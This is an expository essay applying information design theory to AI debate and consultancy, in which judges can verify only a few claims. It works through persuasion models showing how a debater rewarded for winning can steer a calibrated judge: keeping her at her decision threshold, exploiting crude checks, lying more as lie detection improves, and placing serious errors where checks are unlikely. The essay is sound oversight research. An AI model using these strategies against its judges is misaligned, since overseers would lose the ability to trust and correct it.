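# What information design theory predicts about AI debaters and judges who can check only a few claims

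## Debate as a game of persuasion

Information design is the branch of economics that studies how an interested party shapes what a decision maker learns. Standard cases are a prosecutor before a judge, a drug company before a regulator and a seller before a buyer. In each case, the interested party knows more and wants a particular decision, and the decision maker is aware of that. AI debate has the same structure. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and decides between them. AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot check directly. Information design theory is relevant to how much the judge can expect to learn from the debate.

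### Debate, consultancy and critique

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a limit of training by human judgement. Developers often train a model by having people score its outputs and rewarding the model for high scores. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. If an answer has a flaw too subtle for the scorer to find, the training rewards answers that merely look right. A second model could point out the flaw, but its objection may also be hard to judge. The first model should therefore be able to reply, and so on until the dispute comes down to a question a person can settle.

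In the zero-sum game Irving and colleagues described, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears this one line of dispute rather than a full comparison of the two places. Because each debater picks the line most damaging to the other, that line is supposed to stand in for all the arguments they didn't make. Whether it does depends on a claim central to the proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treated this claim as an empirical question for each setting.

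Debate would be unnecessary if the judge could verify everything, but human judgment is expensive. Irving and colleagues expected people to judge only some of the debates, with a model trained to predict their verdicts judging the rest. Eight years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) still describes human labels as expensive, and adds that developers usually collect them in advance, so the labels lag behind the model in training. The work can also be too large to check in full. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many separate choices, several of them defensible, and some unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the analysis around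 the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to evaluate the full output, but could rerun one regression or look up two of the citations. Each such act is a check, and the judge's verification budget is the limit on checks, set either as a fixed number or as a penalty for each one.

In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They gave the consultant one of two answers to defend, the correct one half of the time, and let the judge ask questions. They meant it as a worst-case version of ordinary training on human ratings, where one person also faces one unreliable expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also uses a single model, because a user typically reviews one model's answer. In the "open consultancy" of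 *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This changes the judge's starting odds, because a consultant that picks its own side is right as often as the underlying model is, rather than half the time.

Critique falls between the two formats. A critic is a model whose task is to find flaws in another model's answer. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, a proposer writes a solution and argues for it. The critic then agrees or disagrees, unlike a debater with an assigned side. They also tested a simpler version with no rebuttals, in which the judge decides after seeing the answer and the critic's opening.

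The theory behind the 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Critics soon found that a dishonest debater with realistic power can use little computation to produce an argument that its opponent would need a lot of computation to refute. Li and colleagues offer a protocol that avoids this for problems that can be split into parts, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on any single part. Developers can now also train models with debate, though *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that models will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrain them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate, while AI judges became more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others.

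Most of the theoretical work on debate comes from computer science. It examines whether some set of rules lets an honest debater win, and it models human judgement as a query that returns an answer. Information design starts with the judge's beliefs instead. It assumes that debaters want to win and can choose what to show, and it predicts what a judge who understands their motives will end up believing.

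### The parts of the game

The debate is about a question with two possible answers. The state of the world is everything that bears on which answer is right, including whether each supporting claim is true. The judge starts with a prior, which is the probability the judge gives each answer before hearing any argument. The debaters know more about the state than the judge does, and in the simplest models they know all of it. They send messages to the judge, who may check a few of the claims, within the verification budget, before giving a verdict. The judge wants the verdict to be right, while each debater wants the judge to adopt its side, whatever the truth.

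Michael and colleagues built something close to this game with human players. Two debaters had read a science-fiction story of about 27,700 characters and the judge had not. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine, so a full round exposed at most about 1.8 percent of the story. The judge could stop at any point. If *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* the number of times the judge asked for another round, the judge's score was

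log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

The second term accounts for the judge's attention by penalizing rounds rather than checks. The judge still faces the same kind of decision, since a sensible judge stops when the expected benefit of another round is smaller than the penalty for it.

| In the economic model | In AI debate |
|---|---|
| State of the world | Which answer is right, and which of the claims behind it are true |
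| Prior | The judge's probability for each answer before any argument |
| Sender, or speaker | A debater, or the consultant where nobody opposes it |
| Receiver, or listener | The judge |
| Message | A speech, a quotation, an alleged flaw |
| Experiment | A debater's fixed pattern of what it presents in which circumstances |
| Verification | A check, such as reading a cited passage or rerunning a test |
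| Action | The verdict, which in training becomes the reward |

The theory fits the debaters' motives well, because a developer who rewards a model for winning specifies the motive and can change it, whereas an economist has to guess what a seller wants. The model may still learn to pursue something else. The fit is weaker for the judge. In the economic models, the receiver usually knows every possible state, has a correct prior, understands how the sender behaves, and applies without error Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Someone reading an AI-written research paper may have none of these advantages. The "experiment" row is the most doubtful, because it is an open question whether training binds a model to a pattern in the sense the theory requires.

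### Cheap talk, hard evidence and silence

How much the judge learns depends heavily on what a message can do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) supplied the example economists now use to show this. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half. (At exactly one half she is indifferent, and the model has her convict.) Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. If the judge hears nothing, she acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time.

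Suppose the prosecutor can only talk. He faces no penalty for what he says, and nobody can check it. Economists call this cheap talk. If a statement made the judge more willing to convict, he would make it about every defendant, so it would carry no information. The judge therefore ignores him and acquits everyone. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker's interests partly match the listener's, but this prosecutor's interests don't depend on the truth, and neither do those of a debater rewarded for winning.

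Hard evidence changes the outcome because a speaker can withhold it but cannot fake it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) defines a verifiable message as a statement that must contain the truth, though not necessarily the whole truth. The prosecutor can prove guilt when the defendant is guilty, but can only stay vague when the defendant is innocent. The judge knows that he would have produced proof if he had it, so she infers innocence from vagueness. In every hundred cases, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 70 innocent ones.

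The general form of this argument goes back to Milgrom (1981). *Good News and Bad News* gives the example of a salesman who is paid by the quantity he sells and may conceal facts about his product but not misreport them. If products are graded from 1 to 10 and every salesman is silent, buyers assume average quality. The salesman with a 10 then gains by proving it. This lowers the average among the silent, so the salesman with a 9 gains by speaking too, and so on until only the seller of the worst product is silent. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers adopt what Milgrom calls extreme scepticism, reading any omission as very bad news, and sellers respond by disclosing everything.

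Debates usually mix the two sorts of message. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the free text was cheap talk and the marked quotations were hard evidence. Irving and colleagues ran an experiment closer to pure hard evidence, using images of handwritten digits. Two programs with access to the whole image claimed it showed different digits and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that received only those pixels. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns picking the six pixels, and the dishonest one named its false digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, since a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8 and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues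 attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels belonging to the pen stroke. An honest debater could not refute the lie by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line, so the judge went wrong even though every pixel it received was genuine.

A check has a similar effect to a marked quotation. It gives the judge verified information about one claim that previously rested only on the debater's word, but the judge can make only a few checks.

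Unravelling is also less reliable than it looks. Milgrom stated two of its conditions, that communication uses no resources and that the decision maker can detect when something is missing. Neither holds for a debater limited to 250 characters of quotation per turn, because it has to leave out nearly all of the story whatever the story contains.

Listeners can infer even less from silence when they are unsure what the speaker knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) considers a firm whose investors are unsure whether its managers have any news about a new product. Managers announce good news but keep quiet about bad news, so investors can't distinguish those with bad news from those with none. If the prosecutor in the courtroom example has proof against only half of the guilty defendants, the prosecutor stays silent about 15 guilty people and 70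 innocent ones, and the probability of guilt after silence is about 18 percent instead of zero. Similarly, a debater that cites no source for a claim may be hiding the source or may never have found one.

A yes-or-no verdict causes a different problem. Milgrom's salesman with a 10 speaks up because a better reputation sells more units. If the buyer will take exactly one unit or none, a seller whose product is good enough to buy gains nothing by proving that it is even better, and Titova and Zhang note that he may be content to be grouped with somewhat worse products. In the courtroom example, suppose that of the 70 innocent defendants in every hundred, 30 were at the scene of the crime and 40 were provably somewhere else. "The defendant was at the scene" is then true of 60 people, half of them guilty. The prosecutor proves only that, and the judge, facing a probability of exactly one half,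 convicts all 60. The prosecutor has told no lie, and he has no reason to prove more about the guilty defendants because the judge already convicts them. The same game has another equilibrium in which the judge requires full proof of guilt and the prosecutor provides it when the defendant is guilty. The model does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

### The prosecutor's experiment

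In the original example, the prosecutor instead designs the investigation before he knows how it will turn out. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law obliges him to report the result whatever it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow model the investigation as an experiment, a rule fixed in advance that gives the probability of each result if the defendant is guilty and if he is innocent. The judge knows the rule, and the prosecutor seeks the one that produces the most convictions.

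An investigation that always uncovers the truth yields convictions in 30 percent of cases. The judge's rationality puts only one limit on how far the prosecutor can improve on that. Her posteriors, the probabilities of guilt she holds after seeing the result, must average out to her prior of 0.3. If she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. So if one possible result makes guilt look more likely, another must make it look less likely.

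Let *p* be the probability that she convicts. Averaging gives

0.3 = *p* × (her average posterior when she convicts) + (1 − *p*) × (her average posterior when she acquits).

She convicts only at 0.5 or above, so the first average is at least 0.5, and the second is at least zero. Therefore 0.3 ≥ 0.5*p*, so *p* is at most 0.6.

The prosecutor reaches 0.6 only if both inequalities hold with equality. The judge's probability of guilt must be exactly 0.5 when she convicts and 0 when she acquits, so the investigation has to flag every guilty defendant. Suppose it also flags each innocent defendant with probability *x*. By Bayes' rule, her posterior after a flag is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*), and setting this equal to 0.5 gives *x* = 3/7. Out of a hundred defendants, the investigation flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and it clears the remaining 40. The judge therefore convicts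 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

More generally, if the prior probability of guilt μ is below the judge's threshold *t*, the highest attainable conviction rate is μ/*t*. For example, a judge with a prior of 0.3 who convicts only when the probability of guilt reaches 0.9 would convict at most a third of defendants.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse of the averaging rule, which is that any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some experiment. Since nothing else constrains the persuader, his best experiment can be found by drawing a graph. The horizontal axis is the judge's probability of guilt, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's payoff at that probability. The payoff is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 onward, so the graph is a step. An experiment with two possible posteriors corresponds to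 a straight line between two points of the graph, and its average payoff is the height of that line above the prior. The best experiment can be found by imagining a string stretched tightly over the graph. The string rises in a straight line from the corner at 0 to the top of the step at 0.5 and then lies flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. This string is the concave envelope, the lowest curve without dips that stays on or above the graph. Its height at the prior is the highest average payoff the persuader can obtain. The posteriors he should aim for are the points where the string touches the graph on either side of the prior, which here are 0 and 0.5.

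The method works for any reward. If the persuader's reward is convex in the judge's belief (curving upward like a bowl), he does best to reveal everything. If it is concave (curving downward like a dome), he does best to reveal nothing. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to its side. A logarithm is concave, so a drop in the judge's belief lowers the score more than an equal rise raises it. Under this rule, a lone persuader who could commit to an experiment in advance would choose an uninformative one. If he couldn't commit, but the judge knew he held hard evidence, the same rule would push him toward revealing everything, because a higher belief raises his score and the judge would take silence as a sign that the evidence was unfavourable.

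The prosecutor's experiment also works only if he is bound to it. Titova and Zhang point out why he could not reproduce it with hard evidence alone when guilt and innocence are the only two states. The experiment requires him to let 4 in 7 innocent defendants go, but once he saw that a defendant was innocent, he would prefer to send the message that convicts. Some persuaders are held to their rule in practice. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention the American prosecutor's duty to hand over evidence that favours the accused, and the drug company that must register a trial before enrolling patients.

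Yet the prosecutor also obtained 60 percent without any commitment, by proving that defendants were at the scene. Titova and Zhang show that this holds more generally. When the verdict is yes or no and there are enough possible states, none of them very probable, some equilibrium with hard evidence gives the speaker as much as commitment would, or nearly as much. Fine differences between cases replace the random flagging. This result matters more for AI debate than the legal examples do, because a long technical answer can be right or wrong in a great many ways. A debater that shows only genuine evidence to a judge who must accept or reject may therefore be able to steer the judge about as well as one committed to an ideal experiment.

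Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication between the same players can give the sender more than the envelope, but real persuaders can fall far short of it. In the consultancy experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge began at even odds between two answers. A judge who sided with the consultant when undecided would accept the consultant's answer every time without learning anything, and would be right half the time. The human judges were right 74 percent of the time, probably in large part because the consultants could not commit to anything and the judges could ask questions and demand quotations.

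### A calibrated judge can still lose

The courtroom judge reasons correctly. She puts the chance of guilt at one half for the 60 defendants she convicts, and half of them are guilty. She puts it at zero for the 40 she acquits, and none of them are guilty. She is perfectly calibrated, meaning that she is right as often as her stated confidence implies. But only 70 percent of her verdicts are correct: those for the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. She would have been right just as often if she had refused to hear the prosecutor and acquitted everyone, so the whole benefit of the evidence goes to him. An investigation that revealed the truth would have made all her verdicts correct.

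The judge did learn something from the investigation. Under the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues applied to their judges, without the penalty for extra rounds, her average score rises from about −0.88 to −0.60. But the prosecutor designed the investigation so that this knowledge would not improve her decision. A stricter colleague who convicts at a 20 percent chance of guilt would gain from the same investigation, because she would otherwise have convicted everybody and can now release 40 innocent people. Because the investigation is designed around one judge's threshold, that judge is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever her verdict favours the persuader. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this indifference holds under fairly general conditions, not only in their example.

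If we replace the defendants with answers, the judge accepts 60 of a consultant's 100 answers, and 30 of those are wrong. In training, the consultant earns a reward for each of those 30 wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is good enough, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

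Being exploited is therefore different from being miscalibrated, and a test for one can miss the other. If an experimenter plotted the courtroom judge's stated confidence against the facts, the two would match perfectly. The same plot would show miscalibration in a judge who sees conclusive proof in every case but never reports more than 90 percent confidence, although that judge gets every verdict right. To detect steering, the experimenter has to compare the judge's accuracy with what it would have been if the persuader had said nothing, and with what the evidence the persuader had would have allowed.

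## What a persuader reveals when the judge can pay to check

The courtroom judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation because she had no other source of information. Suppose that, after hearing the result, she can pay her own investigator, who will find out for certain whether the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor then has to consider both whether she will check and whether she will convict. A consultant model is in the same position if its judge can rerun the decisive test before accepting an answer.

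### What a check is worth

A check is useful only if it might change the verdict. Let μ be the probability the judge assigns to guilt after hearing the evidence, and *t* the threshold at which she convicts. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) sets the loss from convicting an innocent person at 2*t* and the loss from acquitting a guilty one at 2(1 − *t*), so she does best to convict exactly when μ is at least *t*. When *t* is 0.5, either mistake has a loss of 1.

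If μ is below the threshold, she would acquit without a check. She would be wrong with probability μ, so a check saves her 2(1 − *t*)μ on average. If μ is at or above the threshold, she would convict, and a check saves her 2*t*(1 − μ). The value of a check is the smaller of the two amounts:

value = 2 × min{(1 − *t*)μ, *t*(1 − μ)}.

The first amount rises with μ and the second falls, and they are equal when μ = *t*, so a check is worth most to a judge exactly at her threshold. If her threshold is 0.5, a check is worth 0.5 at even odds, 0.1 when she is 90 percent sure, and nothing when she is certain.

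The prosecutor's best investigation in the original example left the judge at exactly 0.5 whenever she convicted, where she gains most from checking. He can discourage her from checking by moving her away from that threshold. Suppose everyone knows that a check costs her 0.2, so that she checks whenever she puts the probability of guilt between 0.2 and 0.8. If the prosecutor keeps his old design, she checks all 60 flagged defendants in every hundred and convicts only the 30 who are guilty. If he makes the investigation stricter, so that a flagged defendant is guilty with probability 0.8, a check is worth no more than it costs, and she convicts without one. The investigation now flags 37.5 defendants in every hundred, 30 of them guilty, so he gets 37.5 convictions instead of 30. She is right 92.5 percent of the time without ever checking, up from 70 percent when she could not check at all.

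### When the persuader does not know what a check costs

A persuader rarely knows exactly how much effort a judge is willing to spend. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, each judge has a private checking cost, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1/*r*. A larger *r* means cheaper checks, and *r* runs from 0, where nobody checks, to 2, where no check costs more than 0.5. The persuader commits to an experiment, the judges see its result, and each then decides whether to pay for the truth. The model has a whole audience of judges, but as long as they keep their findings to themselves, the persuader's problem is the same as with one judge whose cost he doesn't know. (The persuader in Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, is more cautious: he can't predict what further checking will reveal and plans for the worst case.)

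A judge checks when her cost is below the value of a check, which happens with probability *r* times that value. When the threshold is 0.5, the probability that she ends up convicting is

*s*(μ) = *r*μ² if μ is below 0.5,

*s*(μ) = 1 − *r*(1 − μ)² if μ is 0.5 or more.

The two lines differ because checking helps the prosecutor below the threshold and hurts him above it. Below the threshold, the judge would acquit without a check. She checks with probability *r*μ and finds guilt with probability μ, so checking adds some convictions. Above the threshold, she would convict without a check. She checks with probability *r*(1 − μ) and finds innocence with probability 1 − μ, so checking removes some convictions.

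Take the familiar prior of 0.3 and suppose that evidence costs the prosecutor nothing to produce. Below the threshold, *s* is convex, so he does best to send unfavourable cases all the way down to a probability of 0. Let *y* be the judge's posterior after a flag. Because posteriors average to the prior, the investigation flags a share 0.3/*y* of defendants, and the conviction rate is

(0.3/*y*) × [1 − *r*(1 − *y*)²] = 0.3 × [(1 − *r*)/*y* + 2*r* − *ry*].

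Its slope in *y* is 0.3 × [(*r* − 1)/*y*² − *r*]. At *y* = 0.5 the bracket equals 3*r* − 4, which is negative when *r* is below 4/3. The prosecutor then gains nothing by strengthening his evidence, so he leaves the flag at 0.5 and accepts some overturned convictions. With no checks he wins 0.60, as before. With *r* = 1, half the judges check each flagged case and half of those find innocence, so he wins 0.60 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.45.

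When *r* is above 4/3, the prosecutor does better with stronger evidence. Setting the slope of the conviction rate to zero gives *y* = √((*r* − 1)/*r*), which at *r* = 2 is √(1/2), or about 0.71. The conviction rate is then 0.3 × (4 − 2√2), or about 0.351. If he had kept *y* at 0.5, every judge would have checked every flagged case, and the conviction rate would have been only 0.30.

| Checking cost | Posterior after a flag | Convictions per 100 | Checks per 100 | Wrong verdicts per 100 |
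|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks (*r* = 0) | 0.50 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 to 1 (*r* = 1) | 0.50 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| 0 to 0.75 (*r* = 4/3) | 0.50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 0 to 0.5 (*r* = 2) | 0.71 | 35 | 25 | 5 |

As checks become cheaper, the judge makes fewer mistakes, at first only because she checks more often. From *r* = 4/3 onward she checks less often, because the prosecutor's evidence leaves her less to gain from checking. A falling rate of checking can therefore be a good sign, and a developer who judged an oversight scheme by how often people checked would misread it.

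### When evidence costs the persuader something

These results depend on the persuader losing nothing by revealing evidence. Lukyanov and Safaryan also consider a version that deducts κ times the variance of the judge's posterior from his payoff. He then loses nothing if he reveals nothing, and loses more if his evidence moves her further. For a prior of 0.3, the deduction is 0.06κ for the prosecutor's original investigation and 0.21κ for full disclosure. An AI debater faces something similar if its developer penalises long answers or heavy use of computation. If the developer rewards it only for winning, κ is close to zero.

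When κ is below 2, the persuader behaves much as he does with free evidence, and cheaper checks make him reveal at least as much. When κ is above 2, cheaper checks make him reveal the same amount or less. He keeps the favourable posterior at 0.5 and saves money on the unfavourable one. Instead of clearing some defendants completely, he leaves a little doubt about them, and some judges then check and discover guilt at their own expense. The unfavourable posterior is

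ℓ = 1/2 − √((1 − *r*/2)/(κ − *r*)),

except that it can't fall below 0 or rise above the prior.

For example, with κ = 3 and a prior of 0.3, ℓ stays at 0 until *r* reaches 1. It rises to 0.09 at *r* = 1.5 and 0.21 at *r* = 1.8. At about *r* = 1.91 it reaches the prior, and from there on the persuader reveals nothing. His payoff after costs falls from 0.27 at *r* = 1 to a low of 0.17 near *r* = 1.86, then rises to 0.18 at *r* = 2. Cheaper checks help him over that last range because the judges' discoveries replace evidence he would have had to pay for.

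The same response can leave judges worse off. Suppose κ = 2.4, the prior is still 0.3, and *r* rises from 1.4 to 2. At *r* = 1.4 the prosecutor runs his original investigation, which clears 40 cases in every hundred and flags 60. Judges check 42 of the flagged cases, which settles those for certain, and convict in the other 18. Nine of those 18 convictions are wrong. At *r* = 2 the prosecutor provides no evidence, so judges start every case with a 30 percent probability of guilt. They check 60 cases and acquit in the other 40, which frees 12 guilty people and raises the number of wrong verdicts from nine to 12.

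The judges therefore check more often and make more mistakes. They also know less in a strict sense, since they are certain about 60 cases in a hundred, down from 82. They spend less on checking, but the extra errors outweigh the savings, so their combined loss per case rises from 0.195 to 0.21. The prosecutor is also worse off, as his payoff falls from 0.246 to 0.18.

Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that, for every prior below one half, there is a range of costs in which lowering the cost of checks leaves judges of every type less informed and worse off. A judge's type is their threshold, the thresholds all lie close to 0.5, and the comparison averages over the checking costs of judges who share a threshold. The range is fairly narrow. With a prior of 0.3, κ must be between 2 and 2.8, and *r* must start between 1.2 and 4 − κ. The result also requires the persuader to face a high cost for evidence.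 For AI debate, it is mainly a warning against combining low-cost checks with a harsh penalty on the length of the debaters' arguments.

The persuader's response also depends on how much he knows about the judges' standards. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, checking prevents as many convictions as it adds. The conviction rate then equals μ whatever checks cost, and a persuader who has to pay for evidence provides none. Lukyanov and Safaryan also study thresholds that cluster around 0.5 to a degree α between 0 and 1. With a prior of 0.3, cheaper checks bring more disclosure if κ/α is below about 0.22. Above that, they bring less, up to the point where the persuader discloses nothing. If the prior is below about 0.18, cheaper checks bring more disclosure again in a further range of higher costs.

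Letting judges share what they find has different effects from making checks cheaper. A judge who may learn from a colleague's check has less reason to pay for her own. Lukyanov and Safaryan find cases in which sharing makes the judges as a group less informed but better off, because they save more on checking than they lose through mistakes. They also find cases in which a little sharing makes the persuader reveal more, whereas cheaper checks would make him reveal less.

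### A judge who can buy any amount of learning

An earlier model gives a much simpler answer. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) let the receiver learn as much as she likes, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty she removes. They show that the persuader can always do as well as possible with evidence that leaves the receiver no reason to learn more.

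Suppose that after hearing the evidence, the judge would go on learning until her probability of guilt was either 0.27 or 0.73. Since evidence costs the persuader nothing, he could provide evidence that leads her to each of those probabilities as often as her own learning would. She would then stop, as she would have at those probabilities anyway. The verdicts would be the same, and she would save the cost of learning.

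One of their examples has a buyer who gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, which matches the courtroom judge with a threshold of 0.5. The cost of learning is λ times the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The buyer purchases without further learning once her probability that the product is good reaches *e*^(1/λ)/(1 + *e*^(1/λ)). As λ grows without limit, this threshold falls to 0.5, and a seller facing a prior of 0.3 makes a sale 60 percent of the time. At λ = 1 the threshold is 0.73 and he sells 41 percent of the time, and at λ = 0.5 it is 0.88 and he sells 34 percent. Lowering λ always hurts the seller and never hurts the buyer, even though she does no learning of her own.

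Lukyanov and Safaryan's less reassuring results come from changing these assumptions. In their model, the persuader may have to pay for evidence, so letting the judges find things out can cost him less. A check is also all or nothing, and only the judge knows its cost. In the worked case with free evidence, judges still checked because the prosecutor could not tell which of them had low checking costs and so could not deter them all.

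Even with free evidence and flexible learning, a judge with more than two options can be worse off when learning gets easier. Matysková and Montes give an example in which the receiver chooses one of five actions from −2 to 2. Once she knows the truth, she wants an extreme action, but the persuader wants a moderate one in the same direction. He therefore has to leave her in some doubt and keep her from resolving it herself. As learning gets easier, he has to tell her less to keep her from investigating, so she ends up worse informed. When λ falls below about 6, he can no longer keep her moderate and reveals everything. This problem could affect a judge who awards a score on a scale, but not one who only accepts or rejects.

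The conclusion that the judge never needs to learn also fails if her check is crude. Matysková and Montes consider a test with a fixed fee that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. Suppose the fee is almost zero and the prior probability of guilt is 30 percent. The prosecutor's best plan is to give the judge strong evidence in a few cases, leave the rest at a 20 percent chance of guilt, and let her test those. A guilty result raises that chance to exactly 50 percent and she convicts, although half of the people she convicts this way are innocent. Overall, he wins 43 percent of cases and she is wrong in 20 percent. If the fee is 0.07, she no longer tests when guilt is that unlikely. The prosecutor switches to evidence strong enough to convict without a test, and she is wrong in only 11 percent of cases. The persuader exploits the errors of a cheap test, so this judge would rather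 have a moderately expensive one. Many checks on AI output are similarly crude, such as a quick test run or a skim of a cited source.

### Checks the judge chooses and checks that happen anyway

So far the truth has had only two possible values, guilt or innocence. Yang (2024), in *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, lets quality vary continuously and assumes that a check reveals the exact quality with some probability and otherwise reveals nothing. In her example, an online platform earns a commission on every sale, products sell for 0.6, and their value to customers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If customers can't check, the platform recommends every product worth more than 0.2. The average recommended product is then worth 0.6, the same as its price, so customers gain nothing overall.

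Now suppose that customers can pay 0.01 for a check that works nine times out of ten. The platform raises its minimum quality for a recommendation to 0.34 and divides the recommended products into two groups. It tells customers to buy immediately when the quality is between 0.50 and 0.92. It gives a plain recommendation to products between 0.34 and 0.50 or above 0.92, and customers check these before buying. The platform's sales fall from 80 percent of products to about 52 percent, and customers now make a net gain.

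The grouping follows from the value of a check. A customer who pays 0.6 for a product worth 0.55 loses only 0.05, so checking would save little. The platform can include such products in the "buy immediately" group without prompting a check. A product worth 0.35 would give customers a strong reason to check, so the platform pairs such products with the very best ones, which keep the average high enough that a customer whose check fails still buys. If the messages in an AI debate worked this way, the claims that a debater presented as needing no check would contain only small errors, and the serious errors would be among the claims the judge was expected to check.

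In Yang's model, the persuader is a platform, and it always gains when checks become more expensive. Lukyanov and Safaryan find the opposite in part of their model, and the difference comes from the cost of evidence. Yang's platform can reveal a good product's quality for free and make the sale for certain, so it never gains by leaving customers to discover the quality themselves.

Yang also compares a check the customer chooses with one that happens regardless. If customers learn the quality at a fixed rate, whatever the platform's message, the platform goes back to recommending everything above 0.2. It can't influence the customers who learn the truth, so it designs its message entirely for those who don't. By this reasoning, random audits of AI answers at a fixed rate would catch some errors but wouldn't make the consultant more forthcoming. That happens only if weak evidence makes the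 judge more likely to check. The result assumes that a persuader who is caught loses only the sale, and a developer could change that by adding a penalty.

The persuaders in all these models commit to a rule in advance. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, remove that assumption and find a similar pattern in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. Senders with the best news make precise, true claims, those with the worst news imitate them, and the receiver inspects these claims at random. Senders in the middle make a vague claim that she never inspects.

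### Why better lie detection can mean more lies

A check in these models reveals the truth about the matter in dispute. A lie detector is weaker, and Min and Ederer (2025) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* that the difference is large. In their model, the prosecutor commits to a rule for declaring each defendant guilty or innocent. A detector flags a false declaration with probability *q*, at no cost to the judge, and never flags a true one.

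Without a detector, his best rule is equivalent to the original investigation, with 30 true accusations and 30 false ones in every hundred cases. If he kept that rule when the judge had a detector that catches half of all lies, only 15 false accusations would escape it, and she would be two-thirds sure of guilt after an unflagged accusation. She needs to be only half sure to convict, so he can lie more. He falsely accuses 60 innocent people, and the detector flags 30 of those accusations, which leaves 30 undetected, as before. He still wins 60 convictions, and she is still right 70 percent of the time.

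The prosecutor can keep this up until he runs out of innocent defendants to accuse. For 30 false accusations to go undetected, he must make 30/(1 − *q*) of them, which reaches all 70 innocent defendants at *q* = 4/7. Up to that point, better detection changes neither side's payoff. Beyond it, the judge gains and the prosecutor loses, and the prosecutor also begins to call some guilty defendants innocent. The judge still convicts these defendants, because a flagged lie proves guilt and an unflagged declaration is only weak evidence of innocence.

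If the judge instead learned the truth half of the time, whatever the prosecutor declared, he could not make up for it by lying more. Min and Ederer show that he would keep his original rule, and the judge would be wrong in 15 percent of cases instead of 30. With a lie detector, she cannot tell whether an unflagged statement is true or a lie the detector missed, whereas with a check that reveals the truth, she also learns when an accusation has been confirmed. A system that verifies claims in an AI debate should therefore tell the judge which claims passed as well as which failed.

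Lie detection is even weaker in more complex settings. Min and Ederer find that when there are three or more possible states, a detector doesn't change either side's payoff, however accurate it is, because knowing that a statement is false no longer reveals which state is true. A persuader who is allowed to make vague statements can also avoid the detector entirely, since "guilty or innocent" is never a lie.

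Commitment matters here too. Min and Ederer consider a prosecutor whose promised rule binds him only one time in three, in a setting where a third of defendants are guilty. Without a lie detector, the judge learns nothing from him, so she acquits everyone and is right 67 percent of the time. As the share of lies the detector catches rises toward 25 percent, her accuracy rises to 75 percent, because he calls guilty defendants innocent in the hope that the detector will flag the lie and prove their guilt. Just past 25 percent, unflagged accusations become credible enough for him to exploit, and her accuracy drops back to 67 percent. It doesn't improve again until the detector catches more than half of all lies.

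## Which claims to check when most must go unchecked

In most of the models so far, one check settled the whole question, and the judge only had to decide whether it was worth making. An AI-written research report contains dozens of claims, and a check settles just one of them, so the judge also has to choose which claim to check and decide how much one confirmed claim supports the rest.

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies the smallest version of this problem. A speaker knows two facts and wants the judge to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on both facts, but the judge can check only one. In one of the paper's examples, a job applicant describes his record in two earlier jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one of his former employers.

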